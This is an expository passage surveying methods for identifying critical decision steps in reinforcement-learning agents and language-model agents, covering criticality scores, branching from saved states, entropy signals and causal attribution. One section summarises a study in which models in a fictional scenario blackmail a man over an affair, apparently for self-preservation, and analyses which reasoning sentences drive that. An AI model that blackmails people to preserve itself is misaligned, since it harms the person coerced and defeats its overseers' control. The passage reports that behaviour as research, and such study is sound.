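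c = 1 / (1 + σ)

A state that tolerates no mistakes has a criticality of 1, one that tolerates a single mistake has 0.5, and one that tolerates nine in a row has 0.1. If even the expert can't survive from a state, its criticality is 0, because nothing the agent does there can help.

Zhou and colleagues use the scores to give critical steps more weight in training. This matters in their games because the correct action in 93.2% of the expert's recorded steps was to leave the controls as they were. The trained agent succeeded in 57.8% of episodes with the criticality weights and 40.6% without them. The weights helped in seven of the nine games, made no difference in one and slightly lowered the success rate in another. This is good evidence that the measure is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the slack is the best way to choose the weights, since Zhou and colleagues didn't report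 a comparison with action-value gaps or another importance score.

In the four-state task, suppose a perfect policy takes over after the mistakes, and losing the reward counts as failing. One mistake at L or R loses the reward, so both states have a criticality of 1. After one changed action at J, the perfect policy still gets the reward by going forward on either side, but a second changed action loses it. J therefore has a criticality of 0.5, even though either action there can lead to the reward. The score depends on how soon an important decision follows, as well as on the importance of the current decision.

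If P1 took over instead, and each "mistake" meant reversing P1's action, the slack at J would be 2. Reversing the action at J alone loses the reward, but reversing the actions at both J and R doesn't. The definition uses the largest number of mistakes that still allows a recovery, even if a smaller number loses the reward. An expert that never makes mistakes of its own avoids this problem.

For a robot, the size of an error can matter more than the number of errors. A gripper that closes two millimetres off target may still lift a cup but fail to thread a needle. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) scores states for robot policies that learn by imitation. It trains an adversary to make the task fail by adding small disturbances, up to a fixed limit, to the robot's actions. A state is critical if some disturbance within the limit makes failure much more likely. This avoids the self-destruct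 problem of the best-minus-worst gap, because the score depends only on actions close to the one the robot intended. But the scores come from values the adversary learns, so they can be wrong in the same ways as other estimated action values.

### How many runs each action needs

Most of these methods restart a simulator from the same state, try different actions and compare the outcomes. In a task with randomness, a few runs of each action may not be enough to detect a difference between the actions. If an action never fails in four runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 60%, based on a 95% confidence interval. If one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 30%, a researcher needs about 93 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

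*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) measured this kind of noise in a simulated chemical plant. When part of the plant develops a fault, an operator must choose among 4 to 35 actions, such as repairing a network link, replacing a module or investigating further. For each of the 9,908 decisions in the dataset, the simulator ran every action four times, with a fixed policy making the later decisions.

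To reduce the noise, the simulator used the same random events for every action, so that the plant experienced the same disturbances in, for example, the first run of each action. This cut the variance of the differences between actions to 14–22% of what independent runs would have given. With the same reduction, the 93 runs above would fall to between 13 and 21.

Four runs were still too few to separate the best action from the second best in 31% to 35% of decisions. Mohammadi Ruzbahani also resampled the four runs for decisions where two faults looked alike. In about 13% of the resamples, none of the original best actions was still among the best. The true instability is probably higher, because resampling only four values understates how much they vary.

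Extra runs are less necessary when the two best actions are almost equally good, since it hardly matters which one ranks first. In about 41% of the decisions, two or more actions tied exactly, mostly because waiting 5 minutes and waiting 15 minutes led to identical results. A researcher who wants to rank states should therefore report an interval for the difference between actions, not just which action did best. A narrow interval around zero is evidence that the choice hardly matters in that state, while a wide one means only that there were too few runs.

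Restarting from a saved state can introduce an error that more runs won't remove. The saved state contains everything about the simulated world, including facts the policy can't observe. In the chemical plant, a failed link and a frozen module produce the same readings but need different repairs. Tracing the link takes two minutes and usually reveals which of the two has failed. But every run from a given saved state has the same fault, so the same repair works every time and tracing the link appears to be a waste of time.

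Mohammadi Ruzbahani corrected this by running each action under both possible faults and weighting the results by how likely each fault was, given what the operator knew. In one set of incidents, investigating first became the best choice in 14.4% of the look-alike decisions where it hadn't been before. The figure was 21.4% in a second set with more high-stakes incidents. A score based on restarts from a single saved state would therefore tend to undervalue gathering information. The correction works if the researcher knows which hidden causes are possible and how likely they are, as a simulator's designer does.

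## Finding the decisive steps of language-model agents

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state consists of the instructions, the text the model has written so far and any results from tools. The action can be the next token, but researchers often treat a whole sentence or tool call as one action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training rewards outcomes such as a correct answer.

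*CARL* gives the example of a search agent that has to find out where Ruth Scurr's husband studied. The agent searches for her husband, reads that she married the political theorist John Dunn, searches for "John Dunn education", opens his page and answers "King's College, Cambridge". It takes seven actions in all, and only the final answer earns a reward.

The states of a language-model agent almost never repeat. If two runs differ by a single word, they are in different states from then on. Pouget and colleagues' method needs many runs that pass through the same state, so it would have almost nothing to count here. However, researchers can easily return the agent to an earlier state, because a copy of the text up to that point is enough. If the agent has also edited files or changed a database, they have to restore those too.

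### Branching from a saved state

A researcher can estimate a step's importance by restarting from the state just before it, as in a game simulator. The model continues many times with the original action and many times with sampled alternatives, and the researcher compares the success rates.

Suppose that 70 of 100 continuations end with the correct answer after the search for "John Dunn education", compared with 40 of 100 after other searches from the same state, such as "John Dunn" alone. The estimated effect of the original search is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 43 points. With only ten runs of each kind and the same success rates, the interval would run from −12 to 72 points, so the search might have done harm.

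Scoring every step multiplies the computation required and produces false positives. For a response of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, sampling 100 continuations per sentence would take 14,400 continuations and about 30 million tokens. Even if none of the 144 sentences mattered, about seven would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

### Sentences that change the answer

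In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this estimate to the reasoning a model writes before answering. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. For every sentence in these responses, they ran 100 continuations starting just after it and 100 starting just before it.

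A new sentence often has the same meaning as the one it replaces, and such a replacement reveals little. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only replacements whose meaning, as judged by a separate language model, differed enough from the original. They then compared how often each final answer came up:

importance = Σ p′(answer) × log [p′(answer) / p(answer)]

Here p is the share of runs that give a particular answer when the original sentence is present, and p′ is the share when a different sentence replaces it. The sum is zero if the shares are the same. It is 0.19 for success rates of 70% and 40% if there is only one possible wrong answer. The sum is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or harmed.

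Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the highest scores. Sentences that carried out a calculation scored lower, although they were the most common kind, at about a third of the total. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence, forces it to answer at once and measures how much the answers change, gives the opposite ranking. Calculations seem most important by this measure because the forced answer often depends on whether the model has reached the result yet. But if an earlier plan made the calculation almost inevitable, the plan was the decision that mattered.

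One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose sharply. The forced-answer method missed this sentence because the model had not yet calculated anything new.

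The main analysis covers only 20 responses, all to problems where the model was unsure of the answer. Bogdan and colleagues did not formally examine error correction. If the model leaves out an idea and returns to it three sentences later, the sentence that originally stated the idea will seem unimportant even if the idea was essential.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, addressed this by resampling again whenever the removed idea came back. An idea's resilience is the number of attempts needed to remove it. They studied four models in a fictional scenario where the models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove and took about one to four attempts. Removing them changed the outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the scale above. With two equally likely outcomes, that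 would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had larger effects.

The self-preservation result is informative because those sentences could have caused the blackmail but apparently did not. The planning result is less surprising, since runs in which the model never considers exposing the affair are unlikely to end in blackmail. Comparing them with the other runs therefore almost guarantees a large effect.

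### Entropy as a cheaper guide

Branching takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for a signal they can read directly from the model. The most popular is the entropy of the next action. In games, low entropy is supposed to mark a critical state, but for language models, researchers usually assume that high entropy does.

*CARL* measured how much the choice of action affected the final reward in 294 states from 70 search tasks. In each state, it sampled different actions, continued each with the model's most likely choices, and computed the standard deviation of the final reward. The reward hardly changed in more than half of the states. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4, so the choice of action had a large effect. If the reward is either 0 or 1, a standard deviation that high means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success.

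States with a high standard deviation also had higher entropy (p = 0.002). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that a random critical (high-deviation) state has higher entropy than a random non-critical one about 71% of the time. Entropy is therefore a useful but far from reliable sign of a critical state, and part of the relationship follows from the definitions. If the model always takes the same action in a state, both the entropy and the standard deviation are zero, even if any other action would be disastrous.

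Branching from high-entropy states did help in training. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with *CARL* scored 58.4 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when *CARL* branched from high-entropy states, and 56.2 when it branched from random ones. Training with GRPO, a standard method that gives every action in a run the same credit, led to a score of 57.0 and used about two and a half times as many actions for updates as *CARL*.

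Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million individual tokens from a model solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. High-entropy tokens were often words that redirect or extend an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". Low-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas.

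A 32-billion-parameter model trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy scored 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, than the same model trained on all tokens, a gain of about three problems out of 30. The gain was 4.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter model, while an 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse.

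These are strong results for training, but they don't establish that high-entropy tokens determine the answer. A token the model picks with near certainty barely changes the model in training, so leaving it out has little effect. Wang and colleagues also varied how randomly the model chose its tokens, and found that reducing randomness at high-entropy tokens hurt performance more than reducing it elsewhere. This is closer to an intervention, but it changes thousands of tokens at once.

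Entropy is a poor measure of a step's consequence in two common situations. First, the model may be choosing between equivalent wordings. If "thus" and "therefore" are equally likely, the entropy is 0.693, which is enough to put the token in Wang and colleagues' top 20%, although the argument is the same with either word. Second, the model may give a wrong action high probability. An agent that always searches for the wrong John Dunn has an entropy near zero at the step that ruins its answer. Resampling doesn't reveal the mistake either, because every new sample repeats it. To find it, a researcher needs alternative actions from another source, such as a different model or a person.

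*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a second model, which reads the rest of the episode and writes advice about a particular step. The method adds this advice to the agent's prompt and treats the resulting change in each action's log-probability as an estimate of that action's advantage. In a corridor with a key and a door, this took about 100 times fewer samples than averaging the returns of completed runs. The theory supports the method only weakly, because it proves that the change in probabilities is an advantage for some reward function, which need not be the one the researcher cares about.

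### Choosing which steps to train

A mix of successes and failures after a step can also mislead, because later steps may have caused it. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a group of runs in which the model gave the same kind of correct response at the step being trained, declining to call a tool that was not yet available. Some of these runs earned the full reward and others earned nothing.

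They separate the two sources of variation by sampling several actions from a state and several continuations for each action:

total variance = variance between the actions' average rewards + average variance within an action

Suppose a model chooses among four actions with equal probability. In one state, their success rates are 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%. In another, they are 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. In both states, the model succeeds half the time and the total variance of the outcome is 0.25. All of that variance comes from the action in the first state, but only half does in the second, where the rest comes from what happens later.

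If every action succeeds half the time and each has only four continuations, the actions' observed success rates will have a variance of about 0.06 by chance alone. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of this noise.

Their definition of a critical state has three conditions. It uses a local reward, which scores the step soon after it happens:

- The action affects final success only through the local reward.
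- At least one action has a clearly higher average local reward than a reference policy achieves in that state.
- The average local reward differs among the actions that the current policy takes.

The last two conditions make the definition suitable for training but not for safety testing. If the model is its own reference, a state where it always acts correctly fails both conditions, even if a mistake there would be fatal.

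Chen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which the agent at first lacks something it needs, a tool in one task and a piece of information from the user in the other. They trained a 26-billion-parameter model on either its response before the missing item arrived or its response afterwards. They measured each accuracy on 200 test items.

| Missing item | Response trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
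|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Tool | after it arrives | 0.0267 | 14.0 | 28.3 |
| Information | before it arrives | 0.0361 | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| Information | after it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

In both tasks, training worked better on the response with the higher variance. The result for the missing tool is convincing. For missing information, the results of training on the two responses differ by fewer than six test items, and the less promising response had only one training run. Choosing at random would also have picked the better response in both tasks a quarter of the time.

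Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use branching to produce the training signal for agents that fix software bugs. They select up to four steps in each run, favouring steps with high entropy and steps that edit files rather than only read them. At each one, they restore the files, sample a different action and let the agent finish. The credit for the original action is the original run's result minus the new run's result, where a result is 1 if the final code passes its tests and 0 if not.

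With only one run on each side, this credit is very noisy. If the two sides succeed 70% and 40% of the time, the credit would be +1 in 42% of cases, 0 in 46% and −1 in 12%. Such errors average out over thousands of training runs, but a single comparison is not enough to call a step important.

After equal training time on the same hardware, including the time spent on replays, the agent solved 41.7% of the problems in a standard benchmark, compared with 36.7% for GRPO. In a smaller experiment, this advantage disappeared when saving, restoring and replaying a state took four times as long.

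### Direct effects and effects through later choices

An early step can change the result directly or by changing what the agent does next. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, separates the two with an artificial agent whose causes are known. It takes four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1:

- The first and third steps are coin tosses that affect nothing.
- The second step, a retrieval, is also a coin toss.
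- The fourth step, a tool call, copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is half the retrieval's result plus half the tool call's result. In the run that Mahale analyses, both results are 1, so the outcome is 1.

We find the retrieval's total effect by resampling it and letting the tool call change in response. We find its direct effect by resampling it while holding the tool call at 1. The average outcome is then 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The rest of the total effect passes through the tool call. The table gives all the effects, including two versions of the total effect, one in which later steps draw new random numbers and one in which they reuse those from the original run.

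| Step | Total, fresh randomness | Total, same randomness | Direct | Through later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin toss | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second coin toss | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, the first coin toss seems as important as the retrieval, because resampling the toss also makes the agent repeat the retrieval, which was lucky the first time. Reusing the random numbers removes this false effect. Comparing reruns with other reruns, as Bogdan and colleagues do, also removes it, because repeating everything after the coin toss gives an average outcome of 0.5 whichever way the coin lands.

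A step can have a direct effect on the outcome even when its total effect is zero. In one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's result. If we keep the same randomness, changing the retrieval then changes the tool call in the opposite direction. The outcome stays at 0.5, so the total effect is exactly zero, although the direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25. More samples would not help, so reporting both effects is safer.

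Direct effects also have a weakness, because they can require behaviour the agent would hardly ever produce. If the retrieval's result changes to 0, the tool call would still give 1 only 10% of the time. In the John Dunn example, the agent would have to search for someone else and then open John Dunn's page anyway.

### Deleting a step instead of resampling it

Resampling a step tests whether the agent's choice of action mattered, while deleting it tests whether the agent needed the step at all. Suppose an agent can open a file with any of three commands. Resampling will give the step an effect of zero, because every alternative opens the file. If we delete the step, the agent has to continue without having read the file and may fail. Mahale avoids deletion because it puts the agent in situations it would not normally encounter.

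Deletion is more natural for information that an agent receives, since a search could easily have returned one document fewer. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter agent answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. A document's causal score combines the resulting changes in the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches. Its static score measures how much the document helps a model that sees only that document and the question.

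One question was which political party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. A document that names the governor as Linda Lingle doesn't answer it, but the agent needs her name for its next search. Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between the static and causal scores was −0.026, so the static score did not predict the causal one. In 35.7% of observations, the document had a positive causal score but did not help the isolated reader.

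That percentage is less informative than it seems, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out. Only 3.3% of observations had a positive static score, so we would expect 35.6% even if the scores were unrelated. The researchers also repeated the comparison with the relevance scores that search engines use, and again found almost no correlation.

Noise could explain much of the missing correlation. On average, the agent's answers became slightly better when a document was deleted, which suggests that many deletions just pushed the agent onto a different path. The researchers had the model always choose its most likely token, but its output can still vary between runs. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 such completions of one prompt produced 80 different texts. Rerunning each search without deleting anything would show how large a causal score can arise by chance.

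### Alternatives, continuations and groups

The choice of alternatives can change a step's score tenfold. Suppose the agent searches for "John Dunn education" 90% of the time, with the same success rates as before. If we resample from the policy, most samples repeat that search, and the average success rate is 67%. The search seems to add only 3 points, a difference that would take about 3,800 runs in each group to detect reliably. If we exclude the original search from the alternatives, as Li, Wang and colleagues do, it adds 30 points.

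Handwritten alternatives can give yet another result. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other runs had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail completely. A researcher who tested only handwritten sentences might conclude that the reasoning has little influence on the decision.

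The continuation policy affects scores as much as it does in games. *CARL* continues with the most likely choices, while Bogdan and colleagues sample at random. If the most likely continuation fails after every action, a step scores zero in *CARL* even if one action would often lead to success under sampling. The critical step can also change with the model. When Chen and colleagues trained a different model on the missing-tool task, they chose its response before the tool arrived as the critical step, rather than the response after, which they had chosen for the first model.

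Grouping similar states reduces the computation that branching requires. Macar and colleagues used grouping to study how a model decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 responses for each version of a résumé, continued once from each sentence, and sorted the sentences into 32 groups by meaning. Averaging over a group gives a usable estimate even with one continuation per sentence. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified, for example, tended to lead to a rejection.

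The groups depend on the similarity measure. Similar wording is a poor guide to similar states, because the state includes everything the model has written before the sentence. For example, "The applicant has managed a team" could help the applicant early in a response but hurt them after a remark about being overqualified. If both uses are in one group, their average effect may be close to zero even though each sentence changed the decision.
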